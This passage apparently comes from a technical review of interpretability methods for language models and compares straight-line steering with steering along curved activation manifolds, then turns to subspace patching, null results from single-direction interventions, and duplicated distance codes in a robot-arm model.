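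Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature. In simulated data on the surface of a sphere, the two methods performed alike when the surface was nearly flat, but straight steering did much worse when the surface was sharply curved, which supports the explanation in principle. Their evidence that the real activations are curved is less convincing because it relies on the ratio of path lengths in the activation space to straight-line distances among an autoencoder's compressed codes, and the scale of those codes is arbitrary. If the autoencoder shrank a flat space to a fifth of its size, the ratio would be 5.

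These experiments also measure the largest change each method can produce. They don't show whether equal steps produce equal changes in rudeness, which would be necessary to set a trait to a chosen level.

### When a straight step is enough

Steering along a curve takes a lot of data and computation. Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for their multiple-choice properties, and their method has to convert every activation to another representation and back as the model writes, whereas linear steering only adds a single vector. They tested their method only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

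Oozeer and colleagues point out that fitting a curve through centroids also requires labeling the examples, ordering the values and deciding whether the curve closes. All of this is obvious for weekdays, but nobody knows what the values of sycophancy are, let alone whether they form a line. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the values in their tasks are known and appear directly as the model's next token, and that the same approach may not suit abstract traits.

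To avoid these requirements, Oozeer and colleagues trained a network to measure the distance between activations by how different the model's outputs are. Their method needs a list of the possible answers but no label for each prompt. Its paths had much lower deviation than the fitted curve for weekdays (0.0085) and months (0.0456), but higher deviation for letters (0.0352) and ages (0.5308). Their method had one advantage in this comparison because it replaced the whole activation, while the others changed only 64 components.

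Linear interventions are often accurate enough when the step is small. A straight step of length s along the tangent to a curve of radius R ends roughly s²/(2R) away from the curve, so halving the step reduces the error by three quarters. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 ends 0.005 outside the circle, while a step as long as the distance between adjacent days of the week ends about 0.32 outside it. On a logarithmic line, the vector that turns 100 into 101 turns 105 into 106.05 instead of 106, an error that would matter in few applications. The error becomes a problem only when the vector is applied far from where the researcher measured it.

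Large changes can also be simple when the start and the target are both known. Adding the difference between the Monday and Thursday centroids turns an average Monday into an average Thursday exactly, whatever lies between them. The experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues show that a straight line is a bad way to reach the values in between, but if those values have centroids, a researcher can go directly to each one. A fitted curve adds something only for values without a centroid. Weekdays may have no such values, because they look more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.

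### Swapping a whole subspace

Patching a subspace lets a researcher move a curved code from one input to another without knowing its shape. In the procedure from *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), the researcher rotates both activations so that the chosen subspace fills one block of coordinates, replaces that block in one activation with the block from the other, and runs the rest of the model. The researcher then compares the output with that of the unpatched run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats many kinds of patching as versions of this procedure. Replacing a single neuron, for example, is a swap along one coordinate axis.

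If P is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace, the new activation is:

new h = h + P·(h from the other input − h)

Swapping a subspace is a linear operation, but it does not require the code to be a straight line. On the circle of weekdays, swapping the plane replaces both of Monday's coordinates with Thursday's, so the result is exactly on Thursday's point. The same holds for a helix or a rippled curve, as long as the subspace contains the whole curve. If the subspace is too small, the swap transfers only the curve's projection onto it.

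In GPT-J, the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted did better than ordinary principal components for addition but worse for multiplication by 1.5. Knowing the right shape helps, but using a wrong or incomplete one can give worse results than assuming no particular shape.

A subspace may contain other features, which the swap would also change, so Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a subspace encodes only one quantity. They considered the risk smaller for the character count, because it is active at nearly every token and so leaves less room for other features to share its directions. This kind of swap fails altogether for the onion codes in small recurrent networks, where no subspace isolates one position.

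### When patching one direction changes nothing

A model can use a quantity even if patching or steering along a single direction does not change the output, though researchers sometimes conclude otherwise. Suppose a model reads the day entirely from its position on the circle, and a researcher patches only the direction from the centre to Monday. Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62 along that direction, so patching it from Sunday into Tuesday changes nothing. Patching the perpendicular direction in the circle's plane as well would have turned Tuesday into Sunday.

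Steering along a suitable direction can still give a null result if the step is too short. Sarfati and colleagues note earlier findings that small steering strengths can have almost no effect on a model's scores, because activations lie on plateaus where the output barely changes. Very large steps can break the model's output. The response may also have levelled off already, so that a real change in the activation doesn't visibly change the answer. Testing a range of strengths, and recording log-odds as well as the final answer, reduces these risks.

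A network may also store the quantity more than once. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found two codes for the distance to an object in MolmoBot, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images. One code covers distances under 15 centimetres, the other covers 15 to 70 centimetres, and their directions are nearly at right angles. Erasing 32 directions of the long-range code reduced a probe's R² for long distances from 0.84 to about zero, but left the R² for short distances at 0.71. Someone who changed only the long-range code while the arm was approaching an object might see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model does not use distance. Because the erasure test used probes, it shows that the codes are separate but not that the robot's movements depend on either one.

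In the same model, an intervention on the angle of the robot's wrist worked but moved the wrist in the opposite direction from the one intended, so a test that looked only for the intended movement would have missed the effect. The model's code for this angle is an open arc, because the joint cannot turn all the way round, and no fixed vector advances the angle from every starting point. The researchers therefore trained a small network to map the arc onto a circle, rotated the activation there and mapped it back. For every degree they added, the model commanded a turn of 0.33 degrees in the opposite direction. When they held the edit in place, the wrist turned backwards by 1.0 to 1.3 times the added angle. This is probably because the edit changed the model's estimate of where the wrist was, and the model corrected for it.

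An intervention can also come too late. Cacioli's weak result in a late layer of Llama may mean only that the information had already moved to another token. Patching the whole activation at the same layer and token is a simple way to check. If the answer still does not change, the later layers do not depend on that activation to distinguish the two inputs, and the null result is not evidence about the direction in particular.

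If patching the whole activation changes the answer, the next step is to patch everything except the chosen direction. If this has the same effect as patching the whole activation, the direction is not needed to carry the change between those inputs. A smaller effect means that the direction matters in combination with others, even if changing it alone does nothing.

Comparing a null result with the effect of an equally long step in another direction also makes it more informative. Gupta and colleagues found that moving along the ring of weekdays hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. An equally long step outside the plane of the weekdays did change it, so a step that was too short, or in the wrong layer or token, cannot explain their null result.
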